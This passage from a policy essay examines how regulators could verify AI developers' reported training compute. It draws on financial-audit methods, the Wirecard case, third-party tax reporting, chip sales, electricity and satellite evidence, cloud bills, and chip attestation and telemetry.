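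The same distinction helps with an objection that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra raises in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She wants the evidence made public so that other researchers can examine it and develop standards. Her argument is persuasive for judgements about catastrophic risk. METR's staff had extensive access to Anthropic's data and still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The objection is weaker for audits of a compute total, because the regulator can fix the counting rule in advance.

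Not all evidence can be public, however. Detailed records of a training run could reveal methods that competitors would copy, and information about security could help attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise it for them. The company's board would get the full report, regulators would get it in some cases, and the public would get a shortened version. When the law requires the report, the regulator should always get the full version. Otherwise nobody with legal authority can check whether the developer withheld the right things from the public.

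Secrecy also makes it easier for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor. The developer could describe its records to three firms and hire the one that raised the fewest concerns, or end an audit that was going badly and start again with another firm. To counter this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement and compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and they call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Where developers still choose their own auditors, as in Illinois, the state could require them to register every engagement when it begins and explain any that ends early. The dismissed auditor would need permission to give the regulator its own account, even if its contract with the developer requires confidentiality.

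## Tracing a reported figure through the company's records

Nobody can tell from the number alone whether a reported 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP is right. Financial auditors have the same problem with a company's revenue, so they break each figure into smaller claims, called assertions, that records can support or contradict. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, sorts assertions into five categories, each of which has an equivalent in the example developer's compute filing.

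| Assertion | Question about the compute filing | Example of a false filing |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | Did each reported run take place, in the period stated? | The filing includes a run that never finished |
| Completeness | Does the filing include every run that counts? | The filing omits a run |
| Valuation | Is the figure for each run correct? | The developer used the wrong peak speed |
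| Rights and obligations | Was the work the developer's own responsibility? | A sister company did part of the training |
| Presentation | Is each run in the right category? | Synthetic-data generation appears as serving |

The period matters most for revenue and user counts. A developer with $510 million of revenue in a calendar year could record $15 million of genuine December sales in January and finish the year at $495 million, below the state laws' threshold.

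### Risks and controls

Auditors first work out where a misstatement is most likely and most serious, and then gather more evidence there. The example developer's pre-training run occupied 100,000 chips for 17 days, so hundreds of people probably know about it. Generating synthetic data took a third as much compute (2.0 × 10^25 FLOP), but it deserves more of the verifier's time because it looks much like serving users (in both cases a finished model generates text) and because, under the European count, it takes the total past 10^26 FLOP.

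The verifier then tests the company's controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors. Suppose the example developer's job scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips, rejects any job without a number from a central register of runs. The verifier can try to submit a job without a number. It can also check who has permission to edit the scheduler's log, and whether managers approved a sample of runs before the runs began or filled in the approvals afterwards. Asking staff whether the control works is useful, but under AS 1105 their answers alone are never sufficient evidence.

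Some controls depend on others. A manager might review a compute report every month and query anything odd, but if the software that produces the report leaves out one cluster, the manager will never see that cluster's work. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), the American audit firms' trade body, advises auditors to test both the review and the controls over the data that the reviewer uses. Even good controls do little to stop a senior executive who tells an engineer to bypass them.

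### Working backwards and forwards

To test for overstatement, the verifier starts from the filing and works back to the records. The filing gives 1.5 million seconds on 100,000 chips for pre-training, which is about 41.7 million chip-hours. The verifier finds the run in the register, adds up the chip-hours of its jobs in the scheduler's log, and checks the number of chips against purchase invoices. If the jobs total only 37.5 million chip-hours, the filing overstates the run by about 11%.

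To test for omission, the verifier works forward from the records to the filing. Suppose the filing reports 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the verifier finds a cloud provider's invoice for another 12 million chip-hours on similar chips. At 40% utilisation, that is

12,000,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the developer used those hours for training, the total is 1.02 × 10^26 and the model is over the threshold.

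For user numbers and revenue, a verifier should look mainly for overstatement, as financial auditors often do. For compute and incidents, the verifier should mostly start from the records and trace them forward to the reported figure. With incidents, that means starting from customer complaints and engineers' alerts and checking what the company did about each.

The result of the forward test depends on which records it starts from. If someone has deleted a run from the scheduler's log, starting from that log won't reveal the run, but starting from invoices or the list of chips might.

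### How many records to check

A computer can recalculate every job in a log, and AS 1105 allows auditors to test every item when they can automate the check. Sampling is for checks that a person has to do, such as reading a job's code to see what it was for.

If 5% of the records are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 59 contains no wrong ones is 0.95^59, or about 4.9%. A verifier who checks 59 randomly chosen records and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are wrong. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 records with no errors, because 0.99^299 is also just under 5%. Dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same sample sizes (60 and 300). The size of the log hardly matters, so 299 records are enough whether it holds 20,000 jobs or 2 million. If the sample contains one error, the verifier needs 93 records instead of 59 to support the 5% limit.

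These figures describe the share of records that are wrong, which can be tiny even when the total is far off. Suppose the example developer's log lists 20,000 jobs for the year, and one of them, the synthetic-data generation job, is mislabelled as serving. Only 0.005% of the records are wrong, but that one label lowers the reported total from 1.05 × 10^26 to 8.5 × 10^25. A random sample of 59 jobs has a 0.3% chance of including the mislabelled job, and a sample of 299 has a 1.5% chance.

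The verifier can improve its odds by sampling FLOP instead of jobs. Financial auditors sample dollars in the same way, so that a large invoice is more likely to be picked than a small one. The chips perform about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, and the hidden job accounts for 1.6% of that. If the verifier picks 299 of those FLOP at random and examines the jobs they belong to, it has a 99% chance of examining the hidden job.

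An even simpler method is to examine every job above a certain size. The chips can't perform more than 1,260 jobs of 10^24 FLOP in a year, so checking all of them is feasible. The developer could split the hidden work into 1,000 jobs of 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP each to keep them below the cut-off. But those jobs would make up 5% of the 20,000 in the log, and an ordinary random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Using both methods leaves the developer with few good ways to hide a run inside the log, provided that the verifier can recognise a mislabelled job. To do that, the verifier would have to trace where the job's output went, since text written for users is sent to them, while synthetic data ends up in a training set.

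### Wirecard and the bank that nobody asked

Auditors also guard against forged records by asking outsiders, such as banks and customers, for confirmation. Under AS 1105, a confirmation is a written reply sent directly to the auditor. A bank statement that the client forwards is weaker evidence because the client could have changed it.

Wirecard was a German payments company in the country's main share index. According to ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, Wirecard announced on 22 June 2020 that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing. The Irish Times (2022) reports that the company also admitted that half of its stated revenue did not exist.

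The accounting firm EY had audited Wirecard for about a decade. People with first-hand knowledge told the *Financial Times* that from 2016 to 2018 EY did not check the balances directly with OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money. They said EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee (The Irish Times, *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*). OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there (Kahn, 2020, *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*).

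EY's defence was that the fraud was elaborate, involved several parties and might have escaped even the most robust audit. It also said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on the trustee (The Irish Times, 2023). Those laws could explain why a bank didn't answer, but the trustee's word was still weaker evidence than the bank's. EY also had a warning in March 2016, when the trustee sent it a written statement about the balances. Wirecard's managers scrambled to explain the statement, and the trustee then confirmed that he did hold the cash.

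Another accounting firm, KPMG, investigated Wirecard from October 2019 at the request of the company's supervisory board, and was much less willing to accept substitutes. *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) explains that KPMG had the trustee's confirmations for 2016 to 2018 but no bank statements or bank confirmations. KPMG could trace €85 million of payments from Wirecard's partners to accounts at Wirecard's own bank, but it could not verify about €1 billion that had supposedly gone to the trustee. It concluded that it could not say whether the disputed revenue existed. Almost all the documents it received were electronic copies that it couldn't authenticate. Wirecard's former head of accounting later admitted forging some of the papers KPMG had asked for, though he denied any part in the wider fraud.

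KPMG also received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. Its interim analysis found no material difference between them and the accounts, and eight weeks later the company announced that the money was missing. Similarly, if an AI developer produces both a compute report and an enormous log that matches it perfectly, the match shows only that the two are consistent.

Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026) gives 14 January as the expected date for a verdict in the Munich criminal trial over Wirecard, which has taken more than 300 days in court. According to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026), Germany's Federal Court of Justice has ruled the investors' model case against EY inadmissible, and the investors' lawyers now want to resume the individual suits that the model case had held up.

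A direct request for confirmation can still go wrong. Before the Italian food company Parmalat collapsed in 2003, it gave its auditors an address for confirming a bank account that belonged to one of its own lawyers. Brian Fox, a former accountant, told Kahn that auditors very rarely check whether the person who replies has the authority to do so. Fox has a financial interest in this claim because he founded a company that sells electronic confirmations, but the Parmalat case supports it.

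A verifier should therefore find the contact details of the example developer's chip suppliers and cloud providers for itself, and ask them how many chips they delivered or how many chip-hours they sold. The regulator could require developers to waive confidentiality for these requests in advance. If a supplier still refused to answer, the verifier could decline to give an opinion, which is better than accepting the developer's copy of the invoice.

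### How often audits fall short

The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, inspects a selection of audits each year and reports how many had a serious deficiency, meaning the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for the six largest firms.

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
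|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four combined (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Smaller firms tend to do worse. Across all inspected firms, the rate was 46% in 2023 and an estimated 39% in 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025.

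A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong. Inspectors often can't tell, because they see the auditor's papers and the company's public disclosures but have no direct access to its books, as PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* explains. At PwC, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26 of the 185 audits they reviewed over three years, and one company restated its accounts in connection with those inspections. Such rates probably also exaggerate how common poor audits are, because the regulator looks for risky ones, and it chose 48 of the 64 PwC audits it reviewed in 2025 on that basis (PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026)).

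The latest improvement in the Big Four's inspection results may not reflect better audits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that their deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% by chance at 1 in 14,000. The post suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient after the Securities and Exchange Commission replaced most of its board and cut its budget, though it acknowledges that this is speculation. EY attributes its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Outsiders can't settle the question because the inspection process is confidential. An "auditor of auditors" for AI would face the same doubt unless it published how it chose and graded the audits it reviewed.

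Deficiency rates measure how thoroughly auditors work, not how often they catch fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that auditors exposed only about one in ten of the frauds reported at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators exposed far more between them. The figure leaves out frauds that the prospect of an audit deterred, so it understates what audits achieve. Still, a regulator that relied on a yearly audit alone would probably miss most deliberate lies about compute.

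### What developers would have to keep

None of these tests works if the records no longer exist. A rule for AI developers would need to cover at least the following.

| Record | Contents | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Run register | Each run's purpose, starting weights and approver, entered before it begins | Finding omitted runs |
| Job-scheduler log | Every job's chips, times, owner and run number | Recalculating compute and choosing samples |
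| Chip inventory, leases and invoices | Chips bought, rented, sold or scrapped, with dates | Checking that the log covers every chip |
| Run settings and token counts | Model size, number format and quantity of data | Calculating compute by the other formula |
| Saved weights | A few copies from each large run | Tracing what a run started from |
| Incident file | Every alert or complaint that staff assessed, and what they decided | Finding omitted incidents |

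The EU's carbon rules require operators to keep their data for at least ten years, which would be a sensible minimum for everything in the table. The ten years should start when the developer withdraws the model, because some models stay in use for years while other companies build on them. A developer that rents chips should also have to keep its own copy of the logs. When KPMG looked for Wirecard's transaction records from 2016 and 2017, which were then two to four years old, it found that the company had no databases of its own for those years and depended on its partners for the data. Detailed readings from individual chips are bulkier, but one 100-byte reading per chip per minute would take up only about 5 terabytes a year for the example developer, which fits on a few hard drives.

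The records should also be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. At the end of each day, the developer could run its log through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one character of the file produces a different string. Each day's file would include the previous day's string, and the developer would send the new string to the regulator. If someone edited a March entry in December, the strings from March onward would no longer match the regulator's copies. The developer can share these strings without revealing anything useful about the training.

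This method proves that a record hasn't changed since the developer sent its string, but the record could have been false from the start. Daily deadlines make it harder to falsify records, because a developer often can't know in March whether its total will be near 10^26 FLOP in December. It would have to mislabel jobs before knowing whether it needed to.

### What accountants have that AI verifiers lack

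Companies keep their accounts by double entry, recording every transaction in two places. A sale adds to revenue and to either cash or what customers owe. Someone who invents a sale therefore has to invent a matching asset. KPMG noticed that Wirecard's reported escrow deposits grew roughly in line with the revenue from its partners. By 2020 the false entries had built up to a balance of €1.9 billion, which an auditor could check by asking a bank.

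Compute records have no balance like this. If the example developer deletes a training run from its log, the rest of the log still adds up. The nearest substitute is the chips' total time, since every chip-hour must have gone on something, but developers don't yet have to account for that time.

Accountants also have settled standards. They sometimes disagree about how to apply them, as the different revenue figures for OpenAI showed, but they can name the rule in dispute. Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for outside assessments of AI as nascent, and add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information.

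Financial auditors also benefit from counterparties whose interests conflict with the client's. A customer who is overcharged will complain, and a bank won't confirm a deposit it doesn't hold, because it would then have to pay it out. Cloud providers and developers have opposing interests in how many chip-hours are billed, so that number is fairly trustworthy. But neither has a reason to dispute whether the chips were training a model or serving users. A developer that owns its chips has no counterparty for their daily use, and some cloud providers are also large shareholders in the developers they supply.

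Someone verifying an AI developer's figures therefore depends more on what the developer chooses to show them. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (*Public vs Private Bodies*, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, including those for company accounts and aircraft, and found that public bodies do more of the auditing where information is sensitive and checking is expensive. They did not measure which regimes worked best, but training records are both sensitive and expensive to check, and a public inspector's power to demand records could extend to chip suppliers and cloud providers.

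## Testing compute figures against chip sales, electricity and cloud bills

A developer can't edit its chip supplier's sales ledger or the electricity company's meter readings, so these records give a verifier much stronger evidence than a second document from the developer. Financial auditors get confirmation directly from a company's bank for the same reason.

A rough calculation shows how much more. Suppose a verifier is 80% sure that a developer's chip count is correct. An honest developer will always have an internal inventory that matches the count, and a dishonest one could produce a matching inventory 95% of the time. Seeing the inventory therefore hardly changes the verifier's confidence:

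0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 81%.

Now suppose the verifier asks the supplier, whose records always match a true count but match a false one only 10% of the time:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.10) ≈ 98%.

If the supplier were willing to cover for the developer, its answer would be worth no more than the inventory.

### Evidence from tax returns

Tax authorities hear about some income only from the taxpayer and about other income from an employer or bank as well, so they can compare how honestly people report each kind. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) analysed an experiment in which a randomly chosen half of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers were thoroughly audited. The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported.

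American figures follow the same pattern. According to the US Internal Revenue Service's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), taxpayers misreport 55% of income when third parties report little or none of it. The rate is 6% when third parties report most of it, and 1% when the payer also withholds the tax, as employers do with wages.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of third-party reporting. The Danish study chose at random whom to audit, but it didn't randomize whose income third parties reported, and a self-employed builder differs from a salaried clerk in other ways, including how hard it is to work out the right figure. *Tax Gap* (2024), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that the IRS can't clearly separate evasion from honest mistakes. The IRS also adds an allowance for misreporting that its auditors missed, which nearly doubles its estimate of the tax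 that individuals underreport, from $145 billion to $278 billion. The audits behind all these numbers cover 2014 to 2016, and Barry Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports that an update due in autumn 2025 is late. Still, the gap between 6% and 55% is so wide that third-party reporting probably explains a good part of it.

IRS officials told the GAO that these reports also make taxpayers more honest, because taxpayers know the agency has a copy. The American state laws leave out suppliers to AI developers. A regulator could get the same benefit by requiring those suppliers to file a yearly return on each large developer and send the developer a copy.

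| Record | Who holds it | What it limits | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip makers, server makers and resellers | How many chips the developer could own | Resale and purchases through intermediaries |
| Electricity and fuel supply | Utilities and gas suppliers | How many chips could run at once | Other equipment on the site |
| Satellite and thermal images | Anyone who buys them | How much cooling the site has, and whether it is running | Cooling that is invisible from above |
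| Building and air-quality permits | Local governments, often online | Planned power and generators | Plans that change |
| Cloud bills | Cloud providers | How many chip-hours the developer rented | Providers abroad, or accounts in another company's name |

### Chip sales, and developers that design their own chips

Sellers' records are the most direct evidence of how many chips a developer has. But Nvidia, the largest seller, often supplies its chips through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, so its records may not show the final owner. The regulator would need sales reports from both Nvidia and the server makers.

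Outsiders who can't see the ledgers have to estimate. The research group Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue from AI hardware by the estimated price of each chip, according to its *Methodology* for chip sales. It calculated that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million newer Blackwell chips by October 2025. Nvidia's totals, which exclude China, were 4 million and 3 million, so Epoch's estimates were about 8% higher for Hopper and 15% lower for Blackwell.

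A verifier who misread the unit on an invoice could get the number of chips wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia's chief executive announced 6 million Blackwells, but he counted the two pieces of silicon inside each chip separately, so the figure meant 3 million chips. Nvidia's "GB200" is a module containing two AI chips, but people in the industry who mention 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 chips.

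Estimates for a single company are much less reliable than these totals. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership records that Meta planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips in 2024, whereas the research firm Omdia estimated that it acquired 224,000. Meta never confirmed whether it carried out the plan, so the gap could reflect a change of plan or a bad estimate. Epoch AI also doesn't explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China. These figures can show which companies deserve a closer look, but settling a dispute over one developer's chip count would require the sellers' records.

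Google and Amazon design some of their own chips, which Nvidia's invoices don't cover, but both still depend on other companies. Google buys its chips from Broadcom, which orders their manufacture from TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Google doesn't publish its chip numbers, so Epoch AI infers them from what Broadcom tells investors. Epoch AI's estimates are weakest for Amazon's Trainium chips, according to its *AI Chip Sales*.

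Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components starts further up the supply chain, estimating how much of the world's supply of advanced silicon, memory and chip packaging each chip designer uses. A regulator could ask the companies that supply these for exact figures, but many are outside its jurisdiction, so it might have to make the developer authorise them to answer.

### Electricity from the grid and from turbines

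An electricity meter measures how much grid power a site actually uses, and a utility has no reason to misstate it. But large data centres increasingly generate some of their own power, so the grid figure alone can understate their use. One example is Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI (now part of SpaceX). According to a local utility document cited by Cleanview, which tracks data-centre projects, the site was receiving 150 megawatts (MW) from the grid in May 2025 and had asked for another 150 MW. It also ran gas turbines. Its permit was originally for 15 turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak.

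Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that the site's IT equipment (the chips and the machines around them) now needs 340 MW, not counting cooling. That is more than the full 300 MW from the grid, so a verifier would need the gas supplier's bills as well as the utility's, and would have to check that the turbines in a photograph match those in the permit.

### Reading a data centre from above

Nobody needs the developer's permission to photograph its roof. Modern AI chips produce so much heat that most large sites have rows of cooling units outside, with fans that a good satellite image can show. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres explains how to turn the fans into a number of chips:

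1. Find the site from news reports, permits or a search of satellite images.
2. Identify the type of cooling and count the units and their fans.
3. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
4. Multiply by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies, which gives the IT power.
5. Divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.

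Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each at a building in Google's Omaha data centre, and used its model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons per minute, converts to about 212 MW.

Most results are less exact. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, its model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Epoch estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. Cooling specifications suggest that the model could in theory be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

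The result also depends on recognising the equipment. Epoch at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. A regulator would need written rules for that step to use this evidence in a dispute.

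Satellite images show that equipment is there, but not that it is running. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to find out when a site has started operating. Permits are another check, because data centres usually need an air-quality permit that lists the number and size of their backup diesel generators. Developers often install enough backup for the whole site, so these figures can help estimate its power capacity, but Epoch warns that this is becoming less common at the largest sites. Permit figures are less independent than a photograph because they come from the applicant. However, the company supplied them for a different purpose, perhaps years before it knew what it would want to tell an AI regulator.

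For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch compared six estimates of the power each building could use. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Agreement like this is reassuring only if the estimates don't depend on one another. For example, Epoch often infers which chips a building contains from its data on chip ownership. But it estimates xAI's chip holdings from xAI's data centres, so comparing the two datasets isn't an independent check for that company.

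Satellite imagery is good at exposing large exaggerations. In January 2026 Musk announced that xAI's second Memphis site had reached 1 GW. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed cooling for about 350 MW. By August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated the site's IT power at 946 MW, close to what Musk had claimed seven months earlier. A regulator therefore has to compare figures from the same date.

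### Do 60,000 chips fit a 130 MW meter reading?

Suppose a developer declares 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips at a site metered at 130 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the Colossus 1 data center had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s and 139 MW of IT power in September 2024, or 1.39 kilowatts (kW) per chip before cooling. Epoch AI normally multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others to include cooling and other losses at full load, which gives 1.67 to 1.95 kW per chip.

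At full power, the 60,000 declared chips would use about 100 MW at 1.67 kW each, or about 117 MW at 1.95 kW each. A reading of 130 MW is enough for 67,000 to 78,000 chips at full power, and for more if some were running below it. So the declaration appears to leave out at least 7,000 chips. If those perform as well as the example developer's chips, they could do 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, close to the threshold in the state laws.

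The developer might have an innocent explanation. Its figure would fit the reading if cooling and other losses raised consumption by 56% instead of 20% to 40%, if the site also housed ordinary servers, or if the chips were newer. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* counted roughly 200 MW of cooling capacity and judged it enough for about 110,000 Blackwell chips, or 1.8 kW each. A site's total consumption is normally somewhat higher than its cooling capacity, so 60,000 of these chips could easily use 130 MW. But Blackwells also do more arithmetic with the same power. By Epoch's estimates, Colossus 2 gets about 1.6 times as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 1 did in 2024. The verifier therefore has to know the chip model to interpret the reading.

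Satellite images couldn't have revealed this discrepancy. The 60,000 declared chips need 83 MW of IT power, so a satellite-based estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.4 could range from 60 to 117 MW. A site with 78,000 chips needs 108 MW, which is inside that range.

A site's electricity consumption can indicate the minimum number of chips it has, but not the maximum, since some could be idle.

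### What the meter can't show

If the site in the example has 78,000 chips running at 40% utilisation, it performs about 9.8 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. The developer could have used any share of that for training, from none to all. The UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses adding tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors to data centres, but accepts that these couldn't show what the chips were computing.

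Electricity use over time can hint at whether chips are training a model or serving users, because a long training run tends to use power steadily for weeks, while demand from users rises and falls during the day. But a developer can generate synthetic data during quiet hours, which would make serving look steadier and would itself count toward training compute under the European rules. Outside records are best for establishing the total number of chips and hours. Dividing that total between training and serving requires other evidence, such as signed records from the chips or a full accounting of chip time.

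### Cloud bills and the law

Ownership of a data centre doesn't show who uses it. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1's computing capacity, though SpaceX owns the chips. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2: Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI business. Such arrangements are often secret, so an outsider could attribute an entire training run to the wrong company. The owner's bills would show who the customers were and how many chip-hours each paid for.

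*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers should use this position to keep records for regulators, verify what their customers are doing and help enforce the rules. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme of this kind in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The cloud provider checks that notification before giving the developer access to large numbers of chips. The Board compares this with airlines checking passenger lists and banks checking customers' identities.

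This check by the cloud provider would resemble tax withholding more than an ordinary information return, because it comes before the developer gets what it wants. The American tax figures suggest that this difference matters, but withholding also collects the tax, and the provider's check does nothing equivalent.

A developer could split a training run across three cloud providers, buying 4 × 10^25 FLOP from each, and none of them would see that the run exceeded the legal threshold of 10^26. The regulator would have to add up the providers' reports, so providers should report customers whose use is well below the threshold. Some providers also own shares in the developers they supply, so a verifier should compare the bills those providers issue with the power their data centres use.

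In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when one of those customers trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Like the stalled rule for developers, the reporting duty rested on President Biden's executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The proposed rule would have done little to test American developers' figures because it covered only foreign customers.

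### Rented chips abroad and undeclared sites

A developer can avoid a national reporting duty by renting chips in another country, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges. The rental payments are harder to hide. A run of 10^26 FLOP on the example developer's chips takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost nearly $140 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A financial auditor should notice that payment, unless an affiliate or investor makes it. The regulator could therefore require developers to name every cloud provider they or their affiliates pay, in any country.

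Undeclared sites are a harder problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes accounting for the use of known data centres from making sure that no hidden ones exist. It treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, including whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. The paper is concerned with governments, which have far more ways to hide a building than companies do. Even so, Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%). The rest isn't necessarily secret, since Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. It also can't estimate the capacity of Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside and can each hold tens of thousands of chips.

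Epoch is more likely to miss sites below 100 MW, but these can still be large. A 100 MW site could run more than 50,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would pass 10^26 FLOP in about eight weeks. A developer might also spread one training run over several sites. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that this will reduce efficiency only slightly. If so, verifiers have to cover small data centres too.

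Sales records can help a verifier detect undeclared chips without first finding the building that houses them. If suppliers delivered 100,000 H100s to a developer and its declared sites have power for only 78,000, the verifier should ask where the other 22,000 are. The developer may have resold them or be storing them for a new building, and it should be able to produce the buyer's receipt or show an inspector the crates.

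## What a chip can prove about itself

Invoices and electricity bills can show roughly how many chips a developer has, but they reveal little about what the chips were doing, so some evidence of their use has to come from the chips themselves. Nvidia's newer chips already support remote attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographically signed statement of its identity and the software it is running. Chips can also provide telemetry, which consists of readings the hardware takes as it runs, such as power draw and utilisation. Telemetry reveals more about training compute than attestation does, but it usually passes through software that the chip's operator controls.

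### Remote attestation, step by step

A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The signer uses a secret key to make the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it without learning the secret. For a chip, the process works roughly like this:

1. At the factory, the maker fixes a secret key inside the chip and issues a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
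2. Each time the chip starts up, it measures its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) with a hash function, so any change will show.
3. The verifier sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the challenge together with its measurements and returns the result.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, confirms that the reply contains the right number, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

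Without the random number, a developer could record a good reply and send it again after changing the firmware.

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data centres, works in much the same way, according to the company's May 2026 description. Software on each server collects the measurements, which the chip signs using certificates that trace back to Nvidia. An online service run by Nvidia compares the measurements with reference values that the company creates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand.

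A valid reply means a genuine chip with a known identity was running approved firmware when it responded. It doesn't show how much the chip had computed or for which model, because the same firmware can run training jobs and serve users. It also doesn't cover chips the verifier didn't know to query.

A chip's identity is still useful if sellers record it, because the verifier can then tell which delivered chips have not replied.

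### Who can alter the telemetry

Nvidia's chips have built-in counters for power, temperature, memory use, utilisation, clock speeds and the data moving on and off the chip. Reading them once a second doesn't noticeably slow the chip, and the readings contain no weights, training data or user messages.

How far a verifier can trust these readings depends on who runs the machine. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, distinguish a developer that rents chips from one that operates its own. The renter controls its own programs but not the underlying system, so the cloud provider can read the counters independently, while a developer that operates its own chips controls all the software between the counters and the regulator. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that a developer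 with that control could report readings it never took, or replay old ones from an approved job while running a hidden one.

If the chip signed each telemetry reading, along with the time and a running count, before the operator's software handled it, the verifier could detect an edited, repeated or missing reading. Nvidia's description of Fleet Intelligence mentions signatures for the firmware measurements, but not for the telemetry. Signing wouldn't help if the operator had interfered with the sensor itself, because the chip would then sign a false reading.

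*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores a way to avoid trusting the counters. The verifier gives the chip small tasks and times them, because a busy chip will take longer. This can reveal that a chip is in use, but it is far from measuring how many FLOP went into a particular model.

### Telling training from serving

Training has a different pattern of power and memory use from serving because it also works backwards through the model and updates its weights. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, including large data-centre chips and a laptop chip, and trained a classifier to recognise the pattern. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

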